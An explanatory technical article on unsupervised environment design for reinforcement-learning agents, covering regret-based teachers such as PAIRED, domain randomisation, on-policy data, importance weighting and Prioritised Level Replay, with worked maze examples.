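# Unsupervised environment design: choosing training environments for reinforcement-learning agents

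## How an agent is trained across many versions of a simulator

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods for choosing the simulated environments in which a reinforcement-learning agent trains. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Most simulators have settings, such as the positions of walls, the friction of a floor or the temperature outside a building, and in UED an automatic process picks these settings while the agent learns. The aim is to train an agent that can handle settings it has never encountered. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the problem and defined it formally. The definition includes older practices, such as randomising a simulator's physics, as special cases.

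### The basic terms, in a maze of four cells

Consider a maze with a start, a junction, a goal and a pit. The *agent* is the program that moves through the maze, and the *state* is the cell it occupies. The only move from the start leads to the junction. There the agent can turn right into the goal for a reward of 1, or left into the pit for a reward of 0. Either move ends the episode. The agent's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose an untrained policy turns right half the time.

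The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an episode that reaches the goal has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from the start, and an episode that ends in the pit has a return of 0. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. Here it is 0.5 at the junction and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at the start. A real agent learns to estimate these values from the episodes it plays, usually with a neural network.

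The *temporal-difference error* measures how far one step departs from that estimate. If the step brings reward r and leads from state s to state s′, the error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Moving from the start to the junction gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.45 = 0, because the step went as expected. Turning right gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and turning left gives −0.5. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state. It is 0.5 for turning right and −0.5 for turning left. Learning algorithms raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage. As the agent turns right more often, the value of the junction rises towards 1 and the error for turning right falls to zero, so the agent has nothing more to learn from this maze.

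In larger problems the agent has to estimate advantages too. The usual estimator, described in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023), adds up the temporal-difference errors from the current step onwards, weighting the error k steps ahead by (γλ)^k, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the estimator uses only the next step, so the estimate varies little but is biased by any mistake in the value function. Raising λ to 1 makes it use the whole episode, which removes that bias but adds noise. For the start cell in an episode that turns right, the estimate is 0.45λ. Many UED experiments, including those of Dennis and colleagues, train agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses such estimates and limits how much a single update can change the policy.

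### Agents overfit to their training levels

The agent in the four-cell maze has learned to turn right, so if the goal and the pit are swapped, it walks into the pit every time. A *level* is one environment with every setting fixed, and an agent that trains on few levels can more or less memorise them. The *generalisation gap* measures this as the average score on the training levels minus the average score on new levels from the same source. Performance on new levels without further training is called *zero-shot transfer*.

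In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the gap between training and test performance on random mazes 3 to 25 cells wide. The agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it.

| Number of training mazes | Training mazes solved | New mazes solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1% | 68.1% | 24.0 |
| 16,000 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 11.7 |
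| 64,000 | 98.6% | 97.7% | 0.9 |
| 128,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.0 |

An agent trained on a thousand mazes still failed on almost a third of new ones. On CoinRun, a simple platform game, agents trained on 100 levels solved 99.5% of those levels and 66.8% of new ones. The gap between success on training levels and on new ones also depended on the network. With 4,000 training levels, it was about 12 percentage points for a small network and about 2 for a deeper one.

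A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), extended the measurement to Procgen, a suite of 16 games with algorithmically generated levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In a separate test, the agents played one fixed sequence of levels, as in a classic arcade game. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. Surprisingly, in many of the games, the training score also rose as the number of training levels grew past a certain point. In ordinary supervised learning, more data usually makes the training set harder to fit. The proposed explanation is that a large random set contains easy levels that prepare the agent for hard ones, so it works as an accidental *curriculum*, a changing supply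 of levels that helps the agent learn. If so, choosing the levels deliberately might help more.

The number of levels needed depends on how much they vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) gives a figure of about 1,000 for tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds, and over 10,000 for Procgen. According to the paper, training on more levels usually requires more interaction with the simulator.

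The problem persists in newer work. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO performs stably in its training environment, but its scores on unseen levels stay low. Agents built on language models can also have this problem. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests 7-billion-parameter models in text environments other than the one they trained in. After training on BabyAI, a set of grid-world instructions, the score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Switching environments is a harder test than playing new levels of the same game, and training on some of the other environments, including WebShop, did improve scores elsewhere.

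### The underspecified environment

Choosing levels automatically requires a description of every possible level. This description builds on the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A POMDP consists of sets of states, actions and observations, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state, an observation function that determines what the agent perceives of the state, a reward function and a discount factor γ. It is "partially observable" because the agent receives an observation, such as the nearby cells of a maze, instead of the full state.

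Dennis and colleagues add a set Θ of free parameters to the POMDP and call the result an *underspecified* POMDP, or UPOMDP. The transition function now also takes a parameter setting: T : S × A × Θ → Δ(S), where Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. The task is incomplete until a θ is chosen from Θ. Fixing θ gives an ordinary POMDP, called a level. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) compares the UPOMDP to a level editor and lets θ control the initial state and the reward as well. In the original definition, θ may change at every time step. The agent normally does not receive θ as an input, so it has to infer from its observations what kind of level it is in.

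For a maze, Θ contains the possible positions of the start, the goal and the walls. Θ is large even for a small maze. A grid of 10 × 10 cells with 25 walls allows about 2.4 × 10²³ wall layouts. For a walking robot, Θ can describe the ground. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) uses eight numbers between 0 and 1 to set features such as the slope (from −20° to +18°), the height of stairs and the width of gaps, plus a random seed for the details. For a heating controller trained in a weather simulator, Θ could contain the average outdoor temperature, the size of its daily swings, the humidity and the wind speed. Each θ is then one climate in which the controller has to keep a building comfortable.

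### The loop between teacher and student

UED works as a loop between two parties. The *student* is the agent in training. The *teacher* is whatever process chooses the levels, and it may be a neural network or nothing more than a random-number generator. A utility function U(π, θ) scores how desirable level θ is for a student whose policy is currently π. One round goes as follows:

1. The teacher picks levels θ for which U(π, θ) is high.
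2. The student plays episodes on those levels with its current policy, which produces fresh experience for the update.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates π so as to raise the student's return on those levels.
4. The new policy changes the scores U(π, θ), and the teacher picks again.

The student trains by ordinary reinforcement learning. UED methods differ mainly in U and in how they search for levels that score well on it. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses p_k for the distribution of levels at training round k. With an adaptive teacher, p_k depends on the student's learning history, so the student's problem changes as it learns, which can make training harder to keep stable.

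### Domain randomisation

The simplest teacher uses *domain randomisation*: it draws levels from a fixed distribution, usually a uniform one, regardless of how the student performs. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) gives this teacher's utility as a constant, U(π, θ) = C, which means that all levels are equally good. The student maximises its average return over the distribution. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the example of an engineer who cannot measure friction precisely and so trains the robot on a wide range of friction values. Choosing levels this way takes little computation, and the method is still used, as in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

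One weakness of random settings is that they seldom produce structure. In the 10 × 10 grid with 25 random walls, fewer than one layout in 5,000 contains a straight wall that crosses the whole grid with exactly one gap, and a labyrinth needs several such coincidences at once. When Dennis and colleagues trained agents on randomly placed blocks and tested them on two hand-designed mazes, the agents never solved either one. The difficulty of random levels also doesn't adjust to the agent's progress. Levels that are too hard at the start and levels that are too easy by the end keep appearing at the same rate throughout training.

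Averaging causes a different problem, which the same paper shows with an example of five levels where a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Each of five others scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Under uniform sampling, the reliable policy averages 75 and each of the others averages 80, so domain randomisation favours a policy that fails on a fifth of the levels. No other fixed distribution helps, because the mean of the five unreliable policies' averages is always 80, so at least one of them beats 75.

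How well domain randomisation works in practice depends much on the range it samples from. Agents Lab's *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a well-tuned version usually beats PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed to replace it, so the zeros in the maze tests are probably partly due to the set-up. Gilewicz and colleagues' results with four-legged robots also show the effect of the range. On test terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, a Go1 robot trained on the full uniform range succeeded on 34.9% of levels. When the training terrain was limited to a tenth of full difficulty, with sampling just as random, it succeeded on 61.6%. The easier training terrain may have helped because it was closer to the test terrain, but training on the test distribution did not always give the best results. On full-difficulty terrain,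 which is exactly what the uniform version trains on, that version still fell significantly short of the best method on all five robots.

### The minimax adversary

A *minimax adversary* is a teacher that picks the levels on which the student does worst. Its utility is U(π, θ) = −V^θ(π), where V^θ(π) is the student's expected return on level θ. Unlike domain randomisation, this teacher adapts to the student, because a level's utility falls as the student gets better at it.

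But the worst level is often an impossible one. In the four-cell maze, the adversary can simply wall off the goal. Every episode then returns 0, the student's value estimates fall to 0, and all temporal-difference errors vanish, leaving no signal to update the policy. Dennis and colleagues observed this on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the adversary could apply extra torque to the joints. They gradually raised the adversary's permitted strength over the first 300 training iterations. Once it reached full strength, the student's reward dropped to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

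Impossible levels also distort the choice between policies. Suppose one policy scores 0 on each of two levels, while another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second, which is impossible. Choosing by worst-case score favors the first policy, 0 against −1, although it never succeeds. PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, avoids this by scoring a level on regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the student's own. Regret is zero when the level is impossible.

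### What "unsupervised" leaves to people

"Unsupervised" here means that nobody has to specify how often each kind of level should come up, or in what order. People still write the simulator, decide which of its settings can vary and within what ranges, and define the reward.

The choice of parameter ranges strongly affects the results. Gilewicz and colleagues set their terrain ranges on one robot, the W01-TEK, so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable. The best method solved 43.5% of full-difficulty levels on that robot. With the same ranges, scaled to body size, the best method solved 19.1% on the Go1 and no more than 5% on the other three robots.

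A parameter space can also contain levels that train the agent to behave wrongly in the environments it is meant for. In an example from Agents Lab, an agent must find its way out of caves where plants tend to grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside, so it should head for the plants. But if Θ allows any arrangement of tiles, it includes caves with lava around the exit. A teacher looking for difficult levels may well favour these caves, because a student that heads for the plants fails in them. The student then learns to head for the lava, which leads it away from the exit in the caves its designers had in mind.

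## Choosing environment parameters instead of data points, and why on-policy data matters

A UED teacher chooses what its student trains on, much as *active learning*, an older technique from supervised learning, chooses training data. In *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), whose own UED method is ActivePLR, distinguish the two by what they select. Active learning selects data points, while UED selects the parameters of an environment that generates data points. Jang and colleagues consider selecting parameters more helpful in reinforcement learning because agents perform well with *on-policy* data, meaning experience produced by the agent's current policy. This reason is sound for some learning algorithms but hardly matters for others.

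### Active learning from a pool

Active learning usually starts with a pool of examples that have no labels, such as 10,000 X-rays that no doctor has read yet. Each label costs money. Ball, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020), in *Ready Policy One*, describe the goal as the highest performance from the fewest queries. One round goes like this:

1. Train a classifier on the examples labelled so far.
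2. Score every unlabelled example, most simply by how uncertain the classifier's prediction is.
3. Ask an expert to label the examples with the highest scores.
4. Add them to the training set and start again.

Suppose the classifier puts the chance of disease at 0.98 for one X-ray and 0.55 for another. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0.14 bits for the first X-ray and 0.99 bits for the second. The doctor should read the second one, because the first one's label is already easy to predict.

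This works because the pool exists before training starts and the label of an X-ray doesn't depend on which classifier selected it. Selection does fill the training set with unusually hard cases, but a label the doctor gave in the first week is just as correct in the tenth.

### Data that the policy makes itself

In reinforcement learning, a data point is one step of an episode: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A policy has to act in the environment before any data exist, so there is no pool to choose from at the start. Ball and colleagues call this the key difference from ordinary active learning.

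The policy also determines which data an algorithm can readily collect. For example, a corridor might have ten junctions, where a wrong turn ends the episode and the tenth correct turn reaches the goal. A policy that turns correctly half the time gets to the tenth junction in one episode out of 512, so collecting even a single data point there would usually take a long time. Once the policy turns correctly 90% of the time, it gets there in 39% of episodes.

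Data also go out of date as the policy improves. After a correct first turn, the untrained policy reaches the goal once in 512 attempts, while the improved policy reaches it in 39% of attempts. Returns recorded early in training therefore understate the turn's current value. An X-ray's label, by contrast, doesn't change when the classifier improves. Experience collected by a different policy, including an earlier version of the current one, is called *off-policy* data.

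### Where the current policy enters the update

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods. They change the weights w of the policy network in the direction that raises the expected return. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of that direction:

ĝ = Ê_t [ ∇_w log π_w(a_t | s_t) · Â_t ]

Here Â_t is the estimated advantage of the action at step t, and ∇_w log π_w(a_t | s_t) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Ê_t is the average over a batch of steps, which is correct only if the current policy generated the batch.

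The case of a single decision shows why on-policy data matters. If R(a) is the return after action a, the expected return is Σ π_w(a) R(a) over all actions, and its gradient is Σ ∇_w π_w(a) R(a). Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, this gradient equals Σ π_w(a) ∇_w log π_w(a) R(a). The factor π_w(a) makes the sum an average over actions drawn from π_w, so an algorithm can estimate the gradient by letting the policy act and averaging ∇_w log π_w(a) R(a) over the actions it takes. Replacing R(a) with the advantage reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its average.

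In the four-cell maze, suppose the student now turns right with probability 0.9, and a single weight w controls this probability through the logistic function. The advantage is 0.1 for turning right and −0.9 for turning left. The term inside the average is 0.01 for a right turn and 0.81 for a left turn. With on-policy data, nine steps in ten are right turns, so the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is the true gradient.

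If the batch dates from when the student turned right half the time, the average becomes 0.41, more than four times too large. If an active learner picked only the most surprising steps, it would pick left turns and get 0.81, nine times too large. In this maze the update would still point in the correct direction. With random rewards even the direction can be wrong, because the most surprising steps may be the unlucky outcomes of a good action.

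### Correcting old data with importance weights

A standard correction for data from the wrong policy is to multiply each sample by an *importance weight*, its probability under the current policy π divided by its probability under the policy μ that collected it. For the old batch from the maze, the weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for right turns and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for left turns. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is the correct average under π.

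For a whole trajectory, the weight is the product of the ratios π(a_t | s_t)/μ(a_t | s_t) over all its steps. *PTR-PPO* (2021) shows that the simulator's transition probabilities cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator. However, small differences between the two policies compound over many steps. The weight of a 100-step trajectory is about 13,800 if each ratio is 1.1, and about 0.00003 if each ratio is 0.9.

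Real trajectories mix ratios above and below 1, but these only partly offset each other. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one prefers the first by 55 to 45. The ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9, and a 1,000-step trajectory with 500 of each action has a weight of about 0.007. Because the average weight over all trajectories is always 1, rare trajectories must have very large weights, and an ordinary batch will contain few or none of them. This policy change is still harmless over 100 steps, where the variance of the weight is only about 1.7, but over 1,000 steps the variance is about 21,000.

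This exponential growth is called the *curse of horizon*, a name from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, the weight of a trajectory converges to zero as the trajectory gets longer, even though the estimate is unbiased at every length. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance is 2.8 for 4 steps, 256 for 16 and 5.8 billion for 64. When these variances were estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes, the estimate was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance is higher, because the simulation missed the trajectories that contribute most to it.

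Weighting each state by how often one policy visits it relative to the other avoids the long product, so the variance can grow polynomially instead of exponentially. But the algorithm has to estimate those frequencies, which is hard when it doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities.

### How PPO clips the ratio

PPO mostly avoids the problem by using fresh data. It runs the current policy for a while, makes several passes over the resulting batch and then discards it. The policy changes during those passes, so the data are slightly off-policy by the end. Schulman and colleagues found that repeating the plain policy-gradient update on the same trajectory often changes the policy so much that it destroys what the agent has learned. Their remedy uses the ratio for a single step, r_t = π_w(a_t | s_t)/π_old(a_t | s_t), where π_old is the policy that collected the batch. PPO maximises

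L = Ê_t [ min( r_t Â_t , clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ]

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. Take an action with an advantage of 0.5. As its probability rises, r_t grows from 1 to 1.2 and the term grows from 0.5 to 0.6. Beyond 1.2 the term stays at 0.6, so there is no gain from making the action still more likely. For an advantage of −0.5, the incentive to make the action rarer stops at a ratio of 0.8. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If r_t has fallen to 0.5 for the good action, the term is 0.25 and its gradient still pushes the probability back up.

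Schulman and colleagues compared versions of this objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the alternatives that penalise large policy changes averaged 0.62 to 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained agent did far worse than a random one.

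According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio but not the ratio itself, so it can't guarantee a small update. Using one ratio per step also doesn't correct for the fact that the states in the batch are the ones the old policy visited. This does little harm while the two policies are close. With data from a much older policy, many ratios would lie outside the limits from the start, and clipping would remove much of the learning signal. PPO therefore needs a steady supply of new experience from the current policy, and any method of influencing what PPO learns from has to maintain that supply.

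### Changing one factor of the data distribution

UED can do this because the distribution of training data has two factors. The probability of training on level θ and then seeing trajectory τ is

p(θ, τ) = p(θ) · p(τ | θ, π)

The second factor contains everything that happens during the episode:

p(τ | θ, π) = p(s₀ | θ) · Π_t π(a_t | o_t) · T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, θ)

Here s₀ is the initial state, o_t is what the student observes at step t, and T is the level's transition function. The teacher controls only p(θ). If it raises the share of hard mazes from 10% to 50%, the student sees about five times as many episodes in hard mazes, but the student's current policy still chooses every action, so each trajectory is on-policy for its level. The policy gradient estimate therefore remains correct for the average return over the levels the teacher currently chooses, and the update needs no importance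 weights.

The average over the teacher's levels may differ from the average over the levels the agent will meet in use. In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) treat this as a separate problem and call it *off-environment* learning, by analogy with off-policy learning. They focus on rare events, such as a wind that crashes a helicopter. Their method samples such events more often than they occur and uses importance weights to recover the gradient for the true frequencies. It also adjusts the sampling during training to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate.

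One test of OFFER uses a version of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. With probability 0.01, the landscape shifts to the right for a whole episode and all penalties become 1,000 times larger. If penalties are otherwise similar, these rare episodes account for about 90% of the expected penalty, but ordinary sampling produces only about one per hundred episodes. If the simulator instead produces the shift in half of all episodes, the weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for rare episodes and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for normal ones. Averaged over 48 runs, OFFER did substantially better than an ordinary policy-gradient method.

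The correction is simple here because it needs only one ratio per episode, however long the episode is. Correcting for a change of policy means multiplying one ratio per step, and the same is true of OFFER's general form, where the altered simulator can differ at every step. UED methods usually omit the correction because they aim for an agent that copes with unusual levels rather than one with the best average performance over common ones.

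On-policy data does not remove the instability that a changing p(θ) can cause. It also does not help if θ determines chance outcomes hidden from the student, such as which of two doors has the prize behind it, because a teacher that picks levels can then skew the odds the student learns.

### Replaying stored steps

The argument so far applies to policy gradients, but some other reinforcement-learning algorithms successfully choose individual data points. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. This target doesn't include the action probabilities of the policy that took the step, so the algorithm can reuse steps from old policies without a product of ratios.

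*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a form of active selection for such algorithms. The agent stores its past steps in a buffer and replays those with larger temporal-difference errors more often. In the standard version, step i has priority p_i = |δ_i| + ε, where δ_i is its temporal-difference error and ε is a small positive constant. The agent draws step i with probability proportional to p_i^α, so every step is equally likely when α = 0.

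Selection introduces a bias here too. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, and the agent has correctly learned its value, 0.9. The buffer holds nine wins, each with an error of 0.1, and one loss with an error of −0.9. If priority equals the size of the error and α = 1, the agent replays the loss half the time, and its estimate falls below 0.9. The agent can prevent this with just one weight per stored step, scaling the update from step i in proportion to (1/(N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of steps in the buffer and P(i) is the probability of drawing step i. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) explains that β = 1 corrects the bias fully. In the example, each replayed win then counts nine times as much as a replayed loss, and the estimate stays at 0.9.

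Prioritised replay remains in use. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts it to language models and vision-language models, and *PTR-PPO* combines PPO with a buffer of whole trajectories and importance weights. Replay therefore lets a reinforcement-learning method choose data points, but only from steps that some earlier policy has already taken, so it can't supply a maze that the student has never entered.

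### Simulators that can start anywhere

In principle, a simulator can remove that limitation too. *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Paria and colleagues, 2021) studies *transition-query reinforcement learning*, in which the agent picks any state and any action, and the simulator returns the next state. In a plain-language article about the work, Mehta and Neiswanger compare this to teleporting between states. This setting is valuable when simulation is slow, as in nuclear fusion research, where simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma can take up to an hour.

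Their algorithm, BARL (Bayesian Active Reinforcement Learning), learns a statistical model of the transition function and plans its actions with that model. It chooses each query by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the *optimal trajectory* τ*, the sequence of states that the best policy would visit:

EIG(s, a) = E_{s′} [ H(τ* | D) − H(τ* | D ∪ {(s, a, s′)}) ]

D is the data so far, H is entropy, and the average is over the next states the model predicts. The algorithm then queries the pair with the highest score.

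This is active learning in the full sense. The next state after a given state and action has the same distribution whatever the agent's policy is, so it behaves like the label of an X-ray. On five control tasks, BARL needed 5 to 1,000 times less data than other model-based methods, and at least 1,000 times less than model-free methods such as PPO. However, most of these methods had to play whole episodes, which Mehta and Neiswanger acknowledge put them at a disadvantage. The exception was a method that queries wherever its model is most uncertain. Its model was more accurate than BARL's on randomly chosen points, but less accurate on the points needed to solve the task.

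PPO couldn't use such isolated queries directly, because its update needs actions that the policy chose and an estimate of what follows them. As a halfway option, the simulator can place the student at a chosen state, such as the tenth junction of the corridor, and let it play on from there. The start state is then an environment parameter, and choosing it is UED. As the episodes that follow get shorter, choosing a level becomes more like choosing a data point.

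### Choosing the policy that collects the data

Many problems don't allow queries at arbitrary states. A real robot, for example, has to move to a state before it can collect data there. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (2022) extends BARL's approach to such problems. Ball and colleagues had already addressed this problem with Ready Policy One, which selects data by training a policy to find them.

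Ready Policy One learns a *world model*, a set of neural networks that predict what the real environment will do. It trains a policy inside this model to maximise (1 − λ) × return + λ × disagreement, where disagreement is how much the networks' reward predictions differ. The policy then acts in the real environment, and the data it collects improve the model. An online learning rule adjusts λ between 0 and 0.5, and each round of collection stops once new data resemble what that round has already gathered.

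On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the median score after 100,000 real steps was 390, compared with 261 for a policy that sought only reward and 283 for one with λ fixed at 0.5. On Swimmer, all three methods had about the same score at that point. Using disagreement about the next state instead of the reward lowered the HalfCheetah score to 319, probably because it draws the policy towards events that are hard to predict but irrelevant to the task.

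The method leaves p(θ) unchanged and changes the π that collects the data. This is not a problem because the world model and the policy learn from different data. The world model learns by supervised learning and can use steps from any policy. The policy trains inside the world model with PPO's loss function, on trajectories it generates there.

### Prioritised Level Replay as active learning

The distinction between UED and active learning is hardest to maintain for Prioritised Level Replay, a leading UED method that keeps a list of levels and returns to the most useful ones. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) calls the method a form of active learning. The follow-up, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), also describes it as an active-learning strategy, while setting out to show that it is UED. Even Jang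 and colleagues, who distinguish the two fields, call ActivePLR an active learning method.

The algorithm scores each level using the temporal-difference errors from the student's last visit. When the student returns to a level, it plays a new episode with its current policy, and the update uses that episode. *Prioritized Level Replay* presents this as a "forward-view" version of prioritised experience replay, because the algorithm uses past experience only to choose where to gather new experience. The scores go out of date as the policy changes, which can lead to a poor choice of level, but the trajectories remain on-policy, so the update needs no importance weight for the policy.

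The same paper tested selection rules taken directly from active learning, ranking levels by standard uncertainty scores from classification, including the entropy of the student's action probabilities. These scores helped in some Procgen games but made no difference or hurt performance in others. A student can be unsure about its next action for reasons largely unrelated to how much it could learn from the level, for instance when two routes are equally good.

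### Both as exploration of a data space

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that all of these methods search a space of possible training data, and that a simulator plays the same role in reinforcement learning as a dataset does in supervised learning, since each defines a distribution over the data available for training. The paper's argument is conceptual and it reports no experiments, but in some cases the two fields correspond exactly. For example, a labelled dataset is equivalent to an environment with one-step episodes, where the input is the state, the predicted label is the action, and the reward is the negative of the prediction error. Choosing a level in such an environment means choosing a data point, so UED becomes the same as active learning.

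The translation also works in the other direction. If we give every possible environment an index number and make that number part of the state, all environments form a single "universal" environment, and choosing a level means choosing where in it to begin. This is formally correct, but it hides a practical difference. The student can walk to another junction in the same maze, but only the teacher can move it to another maze.

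Jiang and his co-authors instead draw the main distinction between *prioritised training*, which selects from data already available, and *active collection*, which seeks out data nobody has gathered yet. They count ordinary active learning as prioritised training. They see UED as a mix of the two, since it searches for new configurations and then samples the most promising ones for training. On this account, even UED is limited, because a fixed set of parameters can only produce the levels that its simulator was built to express.

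They also point out that purely on-policy learning can get stuck when the policy never produces the data that would correct it. For example, a virtual assistant that finds good deals on Amazon may visit Amazon more often, collect more data about its pages and get better at using them, until it never looks at a shop with lower prices. A teacher can intervene by choosing a level in which Amazon is closed, so that the assistant has to try other shops using its current policy.

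The distinction between choosing parameters and choosing data points therefore holds for students that learn by policy gradient in episodes of many steps. Such a student's actions have to come from its current policy, so the safest time to influence its data is before the episode begins. Choosing data points directly works well for Q-learning, world models and one-step episodes, sometimes with a simple correction. The distinction matters in practice because many UED experiments use PPO, a policy-gradient method, even though a UED teacher may borrow its rule for ranking levels from active learning.

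## PAIRED, a teacher network rewarded for the student's regret

A teacher that controls p(θ) needs a rule for deciding which levels are worth playing. Domain randomisation has no such rule, and the minimax adversary's rule often selects impossible levels. In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), Dennis and colleagues train a neural network to build levels and reward it for the student's regret. The method has attractive theoretical properties. The original version often trained poorly, but later changes recovered much of the lost performance.

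### Regret on three mazes

The regret of a policy π on level θ is the best return that any policy could get there, minus the return of π:

REGRET(π, θ) = max_{π*} V^θ(π*) − V^θ(π)

Suppose a teacher can choose between three mazes:

| Maze | Student's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomisation picks each of the three mazes a third of the time, so two thirds of the training goes to the maze the student has almost mastered and the walled-off maze, which nobody can solve. A minimax adversary minimises the student's return, so it always picks the walled-off maze. A teacher that maximises regret picks the hard maze, where the student has the most room to improve.

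The third column is usually unknown. Filling it in would take an optimal policy for every level, and with such policies there would be little need for training. PAIRED therefore trains a second student, the *antagonist*, and uses its return in place of the best possible one. The original student is called the *protagonist*.

### One round of training

In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, one round goes as follows:

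1. The teacher builds a maze on a grid with 13 × 13 = 169 free cells. It sees the whole grid, the number of the current step and a random vector that lets it vary its designs. At each step it picks one cell. The first step places the agent, the second places the goal, and each of the next 50 places a block of wall. A block on an occupied cell has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50 blocks.
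2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in this maze. They see only a 5 × 5 patch of cells and the direction they face. Reaching the goal at step M of at most T earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and failing earns 0.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
4. PPO updates all three networks. The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase the regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

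For example, if the antagonist's returns are 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0, and the protagonist's are 0.80, 0, 0 and 0, the estimate is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65.

Using the antagonist's best return instead of its mean makes a large difference to the regret estimate. Suppose both students have the same policy, which solves a maze half the time and gets a return of 0.8 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and no policy can get more than 0.8. The protagonist's true regret is then 0.4, but comparing the two mean returns would give 0 on average. With four episodes each, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so its best return averages 0.75 and the regret estimate averages 0.35.

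Within a fixed maze, neither student can affect the other's return, so the protagonist can reduce regret only by raising its own return, and the antagonist can increase regret only by raising its own. Both students could therefore train on the ordinary maze reward instead of regret. Dennis and colleagues tried both options. Students learned to solve longer mazes with the ordinary reward, probably because chance variation in the other student's return makes regret noisy. In the tests on new mazes, however, the settings that did best had the students optimise regret.

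### Why the teacher starts with easy levels

The bonus for speed means that a regret-maximising teacher earns more for an easy maze that the student fails than for a hard one. With a limit of 250 steps, the best return is 0.964 in a maze whose goal is 10 steps away and 0.64 in one whose goal is 100 steps away, so a student that fails in both has more regret in the short maze.

The same thing happens in the three mazes above. A new student that scores 0 everywhere has a regret of 0.95 on the easy maze and 0.85 on the hard one, so the teacher picks the easy maze. Once the student scores 0.90 there, its regret on that maze has fallen to 0.05, and the hard maze is the better choice. The teacher produces a curriculum without any explicit measure of difficulty.

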